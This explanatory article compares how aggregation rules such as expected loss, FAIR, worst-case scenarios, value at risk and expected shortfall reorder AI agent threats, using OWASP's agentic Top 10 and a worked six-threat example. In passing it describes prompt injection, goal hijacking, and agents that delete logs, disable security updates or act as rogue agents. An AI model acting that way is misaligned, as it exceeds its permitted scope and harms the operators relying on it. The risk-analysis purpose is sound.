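# How the Choice of Aggregation Rule Changes Which AI Agent Threats Rank as Most Severe

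## What goes into a ranking of AI agent threats

A threat ranking lists the ways a system can cause harm, in order of seriousness. Organizations use these rankings because they cannot deal with every danger at once, and the threats near the top get money and staff first. A ranking draws on estimates of how often each threat leads to harm, how bad the harm is and, in some rankings, how cheaply the organization could reduce the threat. An aggregation rule combines these estimates into one score or rank. A company might multiply frequency by average cost, look only at the largest loss it considers possible, or label its threats "high", "medium" and "low". Security bodies now publish such lists for AI agents, and a company that runs agents has to decide which entries concern it most.

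### How an agent can fail

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments. Most current agents rely on a large language model (LLM), the type of AI model behind chatbots. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes agents as combining the model with external tools, external data sources, a memory and planning workflows. Given a goal, such as minimizing a server's downtime, an agent works out the steps and carries them out, whereas an ordinary generative system responds to a question with text or images for a person to use. An agent may also create further agents for parts of the job.

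An agent's mistake can therefore have immediate effects, and the agent's permissions largely determine how much damage it can do. The agencies sort the dangers into five groups, with a scenario for each. Privilege risks come from permissions broader than the task requires. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits that access, approves payments and alters contracts, and the audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Design and configuration risks come from how the company set up the system. In the example for this group, a customer support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up. An attacker who takes over a third-party scheduling component can therefore reach account functions that should require a fresh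 check each time, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Behavior risks cover agents that act in unexpected or harmful ways, even without an attacker. For example, an agent that installs software patches might be asked to clean up the firewall logs as well, and delete them because its permissions allow it. An agent told to keep a system running might switch off security updates because they cause restarts. Structural risks arise from the connections among agents. A small flaw can make several agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until computing resources run short, and one agent's errors then become the next agent's inputs. Accountability risks concern what happens after a failure. When several agents have each handled part of a payment approval, scattered logs can make it hard to find out which step went wrong.

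One way to attack an AI agent is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in text the agent reads change what it does. The agencies give the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

A threat is a way that harm can result from attackers exploiting an agent, people misusing it, or the agent going wrong on its own. A loss event is a single occurrence with a cost, such as an unauthorized payment. Several threats may lead to the same kind of loss event. For example, the purchasing and customer support scenarios begin differently, but both can end with money going to the wrong recipient. This makes it harder to estimate how often each threat occurs from a company's own records. A finance department can count unauthorized payments without knowing which threat caused each one, and if the logs look legitimate, an analyst may well attribute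 the loss to the wrong threat.

### The OWASP list for agents

For a starting list of threats the agencies point to existing catalogues, among them the work of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose top-ten lists help developers and security staff set priorities. In December 2025 it published its first Top 10 for agentic applications, meaning software that works through agents. The entries, after the short descriptions in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), are these:

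1. Agent goal hijack: malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, because of an ambiguous prompt, excessive permissions or poisoned input.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent reuses, extends or leaks credentials that it has inherited.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: compromised tools, plugins, prompts or other agents alter its behavior or expose data.
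5. Unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code without isolation or review.
6. Memory and context poisoning: corrupted material in the agent's memory or reference data influences its later behavior.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: agents accept messages without checking who sent them, which lets attackers pose as other agents.
8. Cascading failures: an error in one agent spreads through the agents connected to it.
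9. Human-agent trust exploitation: an attacker takes advantage of people's excessive trust in an agent.
10. Rogue agents: compromised agents, or agents pursuing aims their operators did not intend, do harm while appearing legitimate.

In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario present the list as a response to past events and attach a named incident to six of the ten entries. They cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant silently leak data, for goal hijack, an Amazon Q incident for tool misuse, and a Replit incident for rogue agents. Identity abuse, insecure communication, cascading failures and trust exploitation have no named incident. An analyst therefore has less evidence for estimating the frequency of cascading failures than of goal hijacks, whatever the true rates are.

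TechRepublic reports that more than 100 security researchers contributed to the list and that experts from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it. Neither account gives a frequency or a cost for any entry. The numbers from 1 to 10 are therefore of limited use to a particular company deciding what to spend on first. For example, a firm with a single agent and no links to others has little reason to spend on entries 7 and 8. The entries also overlap. TechRepublic describes a chain in which a goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to misplaced human trust. A loss at the end of such a chain could count under any of the four headings.

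### From estimates to an order

To turn a catalogue of threats into its own ranking, an organization names the threats, estimates a few quantities for each, combines the estimates, and sorts the threats by the result.

How finely an analyst divides and names threats affects their ranking even before an aggregation rule is applied. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) proposes MAESTRO, a method that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying AI model up to the marketplace where agents meet users and one another. The analyst lists the threats in each layer, then prioritizes them by likelihood and impact. MAESTRO's top layer alone has thirteen threats, including the impersonation of agents and the manipulation of the prices they charge, while OWASP lists ten for agents altogether. If an analyst splits "data leak" into five kinds of leak, its frequency is divided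 among five entries, and each may then rank below a threat that was not split. A fair comparison of aggregation rules therefore has to use the same list of threats throughout.

Likelihood is most useful as a number of events per year, which can exceed 1 if, for example, a mishap occurs every week. For rare events, this number is close to the probability of at least one event in a year, so 0.01 events per year means roughly a 1% chance. Severity is the loss per event. A single figure seldom describes it well, because most leaks may be small and a few enormous. A simple way to capture this variation is to record two loss amounts and the probability of each, given that an event has happened. Estimating the cost of reduction requires specifying a control, a measure that makes a threat rarer or less harmful, along with its yearly price and the share of the loss it removes. Constantin (2026) reports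 in *The hardest AI security problems …* that Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's work on LLM applications, recommends controls such as read-only tools in place of general connectors and human approval for anything hard to reverse.

The aggregation rule then gives each threat a score, which determines its rank. Some rules use all of these estimates, and some ignore most of them. Others, such as AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agent risks, start from ratings instead of dollars.

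The weights given to different kinds of evidence decided first place in OWASP's other list, the Top 10 for LLM applications. In the August 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) cross-references to the agentic Top 10, practitioners' judgment counted for three quarters of the ranking and a collection of 6,639 recorded incidents for one quarter, according to Constantin. Prompt injection came first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports, based on OWASP's own text, that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by raw incidents alone.

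OWASP justifies its weights by arguing that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" and the count understates the danger. This is plausible, since incident records mostly show attacks that got past the defenses. A low count can mean that a threat is rare, or that it is common but teams work hard and succeed in blocking it. But the same argument could be used to justify almost any gap between opinion and the incident record. Figures on blocked attempts would help distinguish the two explanations.

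The weights matter much less where the two kinds of evidence agree. Practitioners' perceptions and recorded incidents correspond closely for sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second. In a statement that OWASP (2026) published with the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity finds the clearest agreement in excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. The two kinds of evidence seem to disagree on misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or other systems then act on, but in the opposite direction from prompt injection. Misinformation is among the top threats by number of incidents but ranks seventh in the combined list.

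### When multiplication has a meaning

The calculations a rule can sensibly perform on an estimate depend on the estimate's scale. An ordinal scale shows only order, so 4 is more than 2 but not necessarily twice as much. Severity ratings from 1 to 5 and places in a top-ten list are ordinal. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity and ratios are meaningful, so $200,000 is twice $100,000, even after both are converted into euros. Events per year and dollars of loss per event are both on ratio scales, so they can be multiplied to give dollars of loss per year.

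Multiplying ordinal codes as if they were measurements can produce the wrong ranking, as an example with floor space shows. A corridor 2 meters wide and 9 meters long covers 18 square meters, and a 4-by-4-meter room covers 16. The corridor is larger by the same proportion if the lengths are measured in feet. Suppose someone records the three lengths only as "short", "medium" and "long" and codes them 1, 2 and 3. The corridor then scores 1 × 3 = 3 and the square room 2 × 2 = 4, so the smaller room ranks first. The codes 1, 2 and 5 keep the lengths in the same order but put the corridor first, 5 to 4, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of codes.

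The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the distinction between these scales in the 1940s, along with two other types, nominal and interval. The statistician David Hand explains Stevens's reasoning in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996). Length in inches and length in centimeters are equally legitimate, so Stevens argued that one should use only statistics that do not change when one legitimate representation replaces another. For ordinal data, every recoding that preserves the order is legitimate, but the product of two codes can change under such a recoding and therefore does not meet Stevens's requirement.

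Statisticians have never fully accepted this as a rule for practice. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply Stevens's categories today ignore decades of developments in data analysis and fail to answer criticisms as old as the categories. Many behavioral scientists average ordinal ratings, arguing that the gaps between neighboring ratings are roughly equal. That defense may hold for a job satisfaction questionnaire, but it is much weaker for losses, where the bottom category may cover thousands of dollars and the top one tens of millions. The reversal of the two rooms is arithmetic, so it holds whether or not one accepts Stevens's typology.

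### Six invented threats

The OWASP case suggests that changing only the rule that combines the estimates can change the order of the threats, but it involves just two kinds of evidence and one choice of weights. Comparing many rules requires a set of threats with every estimate shown, such as the following set for a single company.

| Threat | Events per year | Loss per event (probability) | Yearly cost of best single control | Share of expected loss removed |
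|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway spending by a looping agent | 50 | $6,000 (always) | $5,000 | 90% |
| Data leak through prompt injection | 2 | $100,000 (95%) or $2 million (5%) | $200,000 | 40% |
| Mistaken deletion of production data | 0.5 | $200,000 (90%) or $3 million (10%) | $20,000 | 75% |
| Compromised third-party tool | 0.12 | $1 million (80%) or $10 million (20%) | $100,000 | 50% |
| Payment fraud through a hijacked agent | 1.2 | $50,000 (90%) or $500,000 (10%) | $15,000 | 80% |
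| Cascading failure across linked agents | 0.008 | $20 million (80%) or $100 million (20%) | $150,000 | 25% |

The numbers are invented and were chosen to show what can happen when rules differ, not how often it happens. The threats, however, have counterparts in published material. Payment fraud resembles the purchasing scenario described by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, and the looping agent resembles the endlessly replanning agents they describe. The third-party tool and the cascading failure correspond to entries 4 and 8 of the agentic Top 10.

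Expected loss, in the last column, is the number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. In the payment fraud row, the company expects 1.2 frauds a year. Nine in ten cost $50,000 and one in ten costs $500,000. For $15,000 a year, the company can buy a control that removes 80% of the expected loss from this threat. The threats at the extremes of the table are the looping agent, which causes trouble almost every week and costs the same each time, and the cascading failure, which occurs on average once in 125 years and costs at least $20 million.

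Three simplifications keep the arithmetic short. Each loss event belongs to only one threat, although in practice a compromised tool could enable payment fraud. Each control affects only its own threat, although a measure like human approval might stop both a fraudulent payment and a mistaken deletion. Each estimate is a single figure, whereas a real analyst would have a range, probably a very wide one for the cascading failure.

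## Ranking by expected loss

Expected loss is what a threat costs per year on average:

expected loss = events per year × average loss per event

When events differ in size, the average weights each loss by its probability. In the six-threat example, 95% of data leaks cost $100,000 and 5% cost $2 million, so the average leak costs 0.95 × $100,000 + 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $195,000. At two leaks a year, the expected loss is $390,000. The same calculation for the other five threats gives this ranking:

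| Rank | Threat | Events per year | Average loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data leak through prompt injection | 2 | $195,000 | $390,000 |
| 2 | Compromised third-party tool | 0.12 | $2,800,000 | $336,000 |
| 3 | Runaway spending by a looping agent | 50 | $6,000 | $300,000 |
| 4 | Cascading failure across linked agents | 0.008 | $36,000,000 | $288,000 |
| 5 | Mistaken deletion of production data | 0.5 | $480,000 | $240,000 |
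| 6 | Payment fraud through a hijacked agent | 1.2 | $95,000 | $114,000 |

Looping-agent incidents happen about 6,000 times as often as cascading failures, but the average cascade costs 6,000 times as much, so their expected losses differ by only $12,000. The top four threats are close enough that a modest error in the estimates could reorder them. For example, cascading failure would rank first if it happened once in 91 years instead of once in 125.

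### Why organizations use it

Unlike ratings such as "high" and "medium", expected losses can be added to give a meaningful total. The six threats together cost the company an average of $1,668,000 a year. This total is correct even if some of the threats tend to occur in the same year, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the parts are independent.

The result is also in dollars per year, the unit in which a company pays for controls. The $15,000 control against payment fraud removes 80% of $114,000, or $91,200 a year, so it pays for itself. (Dividing the saving by the price produces a different rule, tractability weighting.)

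The main argument for ranking by expected loss is that an organization that can absorb any single loss, and faces many separate risks over many years, will pay close to the average. Always choosing the option with the lowest expected cost therefore minimizes what it pays over time. A large insurer is in roughly this position. With 1,000 clients like the company in the example, it would expect eight cascades a year. The company itself would expect one every 125 years, and a $100 million loss might put it out of business before its losses averaged out. The argument is weaker even for the insurer if one failure can hit many clients at once.

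### Estimating the two numbers

Cybersecurity analysts often estimate expected loss with FAIR. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The analyst starts with a specific loss event scenario, such as criminals obtaining personal data through a phishing email, and then breaks its frequency and magnitude into parts.

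Frequency is the number of times a year that someone or something acts in a way that could cause the loss, multiplied by the probability that such an act succeeds. The FAIR term for this probability is susceptibility. The 1.2 payment frauds a year in the example could come from 60 attempts, of which 2% succeed. Splitting the estimate this way gives a company that logs blocked attempts 60 observations a year to work with instead of one or two.

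FAIR divides loss magnitude into primary loss, which follows directly from the event, and secondary loss, which comes from the reactions of customers, regulators and others and occurs in only some events. It sorts these losses into lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, reputation damage, and lost competitive advantage. Analysts can stop at whatever level of detail their data support.

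FAIR analysts usually give ranges instead of single figures, and this can change the ranking. People asked for one number tend to give the most likely value, which is lower than the average when the range extends much further above it than below it. A common way to turn a range into an average is the PERT distribution, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the company still thinks 0.008 cascades a year is most likely but considers anything from 0.001 to 0.05 plausible. The mean is then about 0.0138, the expected loss rises from $288,000 to about $498,000, and the cascade moves from fourth place to first.

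To combine ranges, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, which means generating thousands of imaginary years by computer. For each year, the program draws a frequency from its range, then a number of events, then a loss for each event, and adds up the losses. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, write the total as

Z = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N

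where N is the random number of events in the year and each Y is the loss from one event. If N and the losses are independent, the average of Z is the average of N times the average of Y, which is the expected-loss formula again. The simulation adds the spread around that average. With the example's data leaks, about 90% of simulated years would contain only $100,000 leaks or none at all, and the rest would include at least one $2 million leak. With the cascade, more than 99% of years would show no loss. The same simulated years supply figures for other rules, such as expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst stated share of years.

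But a simulation cannot improve poor estimates. *Risk.net*'s article *Modelling cyber risk* reports that critics of FAIR think its results are still guesswork. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that in security, models built on past data quickly become obsolete because attackers adapt to new defenses. Defenders of FAIR can reply that a ranking without numbers also involves guesses, and that written ranges at least let a colleague see which guess to dispute.

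Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make that argument for their own estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their project, led by SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success, and simulate the result to get an expected yearly loss. They first estimate a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI, then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. An LLM role-playing five different experts supplied estimates on a larger scale.

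With the AI systems of October 2025, expected loss rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Human experts and experts simulated by an LLM gave fairly similar probabilities, with the LLM's within 6% of the humans' on average. They disagreed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the LLM's estimates were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimated increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the LLM's. The humans' distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the results.

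AI seemed to reduce the risk in two scenarios, partly because the LLM often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the lopsided ones in the baseline, which alone lowers the average. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also study criminals and states using AI to attack, so a company could apply their method to its own agents but could not reuse their figures.

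*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes this line of work as resting on a small number of publications.

### Counting each loss once

A total of expected losses is correct only if each loss is counted once, which is hard to ensure with a list of threats. Kovrr's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 Into Expected Loss* (2026) explains that the OWASP list of agent threats mixes different stages of an incident. Some entries, such as goal hijack and memory poisoning, are ways in. Others, such as tool misuse, are ways for an incident to spread, while cascading failures and rogue agents are end results. An incident that runs from goal hijack through tool misuse to a cascading failure fits three entries, so a company that records the full cost under each will count the same loss three times.

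Kovrr sells risk quantification software, but there is evidence of the overlap from elsewhere. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent failures and demonstrated weaknesses, and matched each one to the OWASP entries it involved. The 451 records within the list's scope received 964 labels, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 of them received more than one. If the losses were spread evenly over those records, recording each loss under every matching entry would more than double the total. The researchers assigned many of the labels by rule and warn against using the counts to rank risks. (Their employer also sells agent security products.)

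Double counting can change the order of threats as well as the total. The six-threat example assumes that each loss event belongs to one threat. Suppose instead that half of all cascades start with a compromised third-party tool, and an analyst counts the cost of those cascades in both the tool's row and the cascade's row. The tool's expected loss rises by $144,000 to $480,000, moving the tool above the data leak in the ranking.

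The remedy is to list loss events and treat the threats as paths to them. Kovrr gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and can make payments below a set limit. The loss event is an unauthorized payment. Four paths lead to it: a poisoned invoice, a fraudulent instruction from another agent, an outsider's use of the agent's credentials, and a compromised tool. The event's frequency is the sum of the four paths' frequencies, provided the analyst assigns each incident to only one path. The size of the loss depends on the payment limit and how many payments can be made before someone notices. Ten payments of $5,000 would produce the ordinary $50,000 fraud in the six-threat example, whichever path the attacker took.

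FAIR works the same way, because it estimates the frequency and cost of a defined loss event. Murray and colleagues take a similar precaution within a single attack by sometimes leaving out the step of evading defenses, or setting its probability of success to 100%, when the estimates for other steps already account for it.

Kovrr sorts one of the ten entries inconsistently. It places identity and privilege abuse among the ways of spreading, which it says affect severity but not frequency, yet it treats stolen credentials as a path with its own frequency. Attackers can use credentials either to get in or to go further once inside. The inconsistency matters little for a register of loss events, because an analyst can describe the whole path without assigning each step to a category.

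A register of loss events does not determine how to rank the threats behind them. If a fraud requires both a hijacked goal and a misused tool, stopping either one prevents it, so the whole loss could be attributed to either threat. The company can rank the threats by how much it would save by eliminating each one on its own, but it cannot add those savings together, because that would count the same loss twice.

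### How often agents fail

Surveys suggest that agent incidents are common, but their estimates vary widely. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65% of organizations reported at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. According to The Paypers, 418 IT and security professionals answered the survey online in January. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), published five days earlier, found that nearly half of organizations had had an agent-related security incident. Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed more than 800 people and reports that 98% of organizations have already had a disruptive agent-related incident. These surveys were respectively commissioned or supported by Token Security, Zenity and Rubrik, security companies that all have an interest in high figures. The estimates probably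 differ in large part because the surveys count different things as incidents. A "disruptive" incident, for example, could be an outage with no attacker involved.

If every organization faced the same steady rate of independent incidents, 65% having at least one in a year would correspond to about 1.05 incidents per organization per year. But organizations run very different numbers of agents, and the 65% covers every kind of incident, from trivial errors to major leaks. The breakdown by consequence is more useful. Of the organizations with an incident, 61% reported data exposure and 43% operational disruption, so about 40% of all respondents had an agent expose data during the year. These figures do not show how many of the exposures came from prompt injection or what they cost.

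Public collections of incidents give more detail about causes, but no rates. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws 695 incidents from two repositories of AI failures, whereas Kumar and colleagues have 487 records from 17 kinds of source. The second collection includes 86 demonstrations by researchers, only three of which did real harm. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. That share is not the probability that an agent failure causes harm, because it depends heavily on who publishes. It rose to 40% when the researchers removed the ten websites that had supplied the most records. The records also don't show how many agents ran without incident, and too few include financial losses for the researchers to analyze those losses.

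The evidence is better for cyber incidents in general. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), sponsored by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, draws on a database of more than 150,000 incidents. It estimates that a typical firm has a 9.3% chance of at least one significant incident in a year, up from 2.5% in 2008. The figure varies by industry, from 4.1% in entertainment to 11.2% in manufacturing. The agent surveys report much higher rates, and much of the difference must come from the threshold for counting an incident. The database contains incidents serious enough to appear in court cases, company filings or breach notices, whereas survey respondents can also report incidents that never became public. An analyst who combines a survey's frequency with the average cost of a publicly reported breach will therefore overstate the expected loss, perhaps enormously.

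### What incidents cost

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives the most specific cost figures for attacks on AI, from a study of 602 organizations that had suffered data breaches. The average breach cost $4.99 million. About one in five organizations reported an attack on AI models or applications, and incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million. The one in five is a share of breached organizations, not a yearly risk. It amounts to about 120 organizations, and only some of them reported prompt injection, so the $5.89 million average is based on fewer than that.

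Executives' own estimates are rougher. In a survey reported by SecurityBrief Asia, 21% said their most significant AI-related security incident had cost $1 million or more, while 17% put their total yearly cost from AI incidents between $10 million and $24.9 million. The companies in the second group may have had many incidents or a few very expensive ones, or respondents may have answered the second question loosely.

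Losses vary widely with company size. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. In that study, 0.7% of claims from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. IBM's average is therefore a poor guide to what a breach would cost a small firm.

### Heavy tails

Another weakness of all these averages is that a few enormous losses can determine them. In the six-threat example, one cascade in five costs $100 million. If that figure were $300 million instead, the average cascade would cost $76 million and the expected loss would be 0.008 × $76,000,000 = $608,000. The cascade would move from fourth place to first, well ahead of the data leak. Any figure above about $164 million would put it first. These more expensive cascades occur once in 625 years in the example, so the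 company has no experience to help it choose between $100 million and $300 million.

Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Malavasi and colleagues studied 3,792 losses from 2008 to 2020, taken from a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber events. They had to leave out most of the events because financial or company details were missing. For malicious data breaches, the median loss was $0.53 million, about a fiftieth of the $24.94 million mean. For cyber extortion, the median was $10,000 and the mean $630,000.

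Averages from a company's own records are especially unreliable when losses look like this. This is true even for the mild two-value data leak in the example. Over five years the company would see about ten leaks, and there is a 60% chance that none of them would be a $2 million leak. The company would then estimate the average loss per leak at $100,000 and the expected annual loss at $200,000, and the data leak would fall from first place to fifth. With one $2 million leak among the ten, the estimated annual loss would be $580,000. No sample of ten leaks can produce the true figure of $390,000.

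For some heavy-tailed distributions the problem never goes away, however much data one collects. In the simplest case, a Pareto distribution, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest loss and α, the tail index, sets how quickly large losses become rare. If α is above 1, the mean is αm / (α − 1). With α = 2 this is twice the smallest loss, and with α = 1.1 it is eleven times as large. At α = 1 or below, the mean is infinite. The average of any actual sample is still finite, but it tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because a new record loss eventually outweighs everything before it.

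Several analyses put cyber losses in this range. Malavasi and colleagues found typical tail indices below 0.5, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 from other researchers. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied more than 150 events that each hit at least two insured organizations between 2020 and 2024, using the number of victims as a stand-in for economic loss. They found that an event ten times larger was only five to seven times less likely. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds between 1.4 and 2 times as much to the expected loss as the step below it, so the expected loss is infinite if event size has no upper limit. This result applies to damage across many organizations, not to a single company's losses.

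By contrast, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analyzed cyber complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie Nationale, a national police force, and concluded that the expected loss is finite. Studies of breach size also disagree about whether the mean is finite. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes one that found a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of identities lost per incident, and another that fitted a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed but has a finite mean. The results may differ because the sources record different things, since losses large enough to become public are not a random sample of all losses.

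The dispute matters less for a single company, which cannot lose more than it is worth. That ceiling makes the expected loss finite, but it also affects how large the expected loss is. With a tail index of 0.7 and a ceiling far above the smallest loss, raising the ceiling tenfold roughly doubles the expected loss. An analyst should therefore state the largest loss assumed for each threat and check whether changing it would change the ranking. Leaving out extreme losses only hides the problem. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), for instance, covered breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records, so its average excludes the largest breaches.

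### Borrowed rates and judgment

Some agent threats resemble older ones closely enough that a company can start from existing frequencies. Kovrr puts three OWASP entries in this group: identity and privilege abuse, supply chain compromise, and unexpected code execution. For identity and privilege abuse, the Cyentia Institute reports that attackers used compromised credentials in 43% to 60% of incidents over the past decade. Combined with the 9.3% yearly chance of an incident, this suggests that a typical firm has a 4% to 6% yearly chance of a significant incident involving compromised credentials. The company would then adjust this estimate for its agents, downward because they hold only some of its credentials and upward if those credentials are unusually powerful.

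Goal hijack, memory poisoning and rogue behavior have no comparable history, according to Kovrr, so their frequencies must be estimated by judgment and given as a range. The same is probably true of cascading failures among agents. Exploitation of people's trust in agents has a partial precedent in ordinary phishing and social engineering. Losses from those attacks, with a median of $0.55 million and a mean of $8.91 million in the data of Malavasi and colleagues, give some idea of how large the losses could be, but not of how often people will believe a compromised agent.

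Frequency and loss can also differ in how much evidence supports them. For the six threats in the example, a company might use these sources:

| Threat | Events per year | Loss per event |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway spending | Its own bills, after a few months | Its own bills |
| Data leak through prompt injection | Judgment, helped by logs of blocked attempts | Data breach costs for companies of similar size |
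| Mistaken deletion | Its own logs, including near misses | Cost of restoring the data and of downtime |
| Compromised third-party tool | Past software supply chain attacks, adjusted | Breach and outage costs, with an explicit ceiling |
| Payment fraud | Credential theft rates for one path, judgment for hijacking | Payment limit × payments possible before detection |
| Cascading failure | Judgment | Judgment |

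The estimate for runaway spending could be accurate to within a few percent after one year, but the estimate for the cascade could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, enough to rank the cascade anywhere from first to last.

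## Ranking by the worst case

A company that cannot tell whether a cascading failure will happen once in 12 years or once in 1,200 may still have some idea of what one could cost. Worst-case rules rank threats mainly by that cost. The simplest version scores each threat by the largest loss considered possible, whatever its probability. The six-threat example then has this order:

| Rank | Threat | Largest loss | Rank by expected loss |
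|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cascading failure across linked agents | $100 million | 4 |
| 2 | Compromised third-party tool | $10 million | 2 |
| 3 | Mistaken deletion of production data | $3 million | 5 |
| 4 | Data leak through prompt injection | $2 million | 1 |
| 5 | Payment fraud through a hijacked agent | $500,000 | 6 |
| 6 | Runaway spending by a looping agent | $6,000 | 3 |

Frequency does not affect this ranking, which would be the same even if cascades happened once in 125 million years. Runaway spending costs the company about $300,000 in an ordinary year, but it ranks last by a wide margin because the rule compares losses from single events. Several variants still focus on bad outcomes but also account for probability.

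### The reasonable worst case

The UK government's National Risk Register lists the most serious risks facing the country. It describes each risk by a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In one scenario, a water company loses control of its systems in a cyberattack and needs several months to recover. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the register gives this a likelihood of 5–25% and assumes up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

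The register therefore rates a risk's severity by its worst case, but still considers likelihood when comparing risks. Officials estimate the chance of that worst case over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious threats, which change faster.

Choosing one scenario per risk is meant to keep assessors from comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others, according to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" and based on evidence such as intelligence reports, data or historical precedent.

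The ranking depends on which extremes the assessor excludes. Suppose the company in the example ignores any loss that occurs less than once in 500 years. This excludes the $100 million cascade, which occurs once in 625 years, but not the $20 million cascade, which occurs once in 156 years, so cascading failure still ranks first. If the company instead ignores losses rarer than once in 100 years, it excludes all cascades, and the compromised tool ranks first.

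### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Two measures from finance replace the judgment about plausibility with a stated probability. Value at risk is the loss that a company will not exceed in a given share of years, such as 99%:

VaR at level p = the smallest x for which P(yearly loss ≤ x) ≥ p

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining years, so at the 99% level it is the average over the worst 1%:

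ES at level p = average yearly loss in the worst (1 − p) share of years

Both are easy to calculate if each threat causes at most one event a year. That assumption is reasonable for the cascade and the compromised tool, but less accurate for mistaken deletion, which happens once every two years on average.

Out of 1,000 years, a cascade would cost $100 million in 1.6 years and $20 million in 6.4 years. The other 992 years would have no cascade. At the 99% level the value at risk is therefore zero, since 99.2% of years pass without any loss. The worst ten years, however, contain all the cascades plus two years without one, so the expected shortfall is (1.6 × $100 million + 6.4 × $20 million) / 10 = $28.8 million. The compromised tool causes a $10 million loss in 24 of the 1,000 years, more than enough to fill the worst ten, so it scores $10 million on both measures. These are the results for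 three levels:

| Measure | Cascading failure | Compromised tool | Mistaken deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 90% | $0 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Expected shortfall, 90% | $2.88 million | $3.16 million | $1.6 million |
| Value at risk, 99% | $0 | $10 million | $3 million |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $28.8 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| Value at risk, 99.5% | $20 million | $10 million | $3 million |
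| Expected shortfall, 99.5% | $45.6 million | $10 million | $3 million |

Raising the level from 99% to 99.5% moves the cascade from last place to first by value at risk. Expected shortfall changes more gradually. At a level of 0%, it covers all years and equals the expected loss. As the level approaches 100%, it approaches the loss in the worst possible year. In the example, the compromised tool ranks above the cascade at every level below 92.8%, and the cascade ranks higher at every level above that. Anyone who reports an expected-shortfall ranking should therefore state and justify the level.

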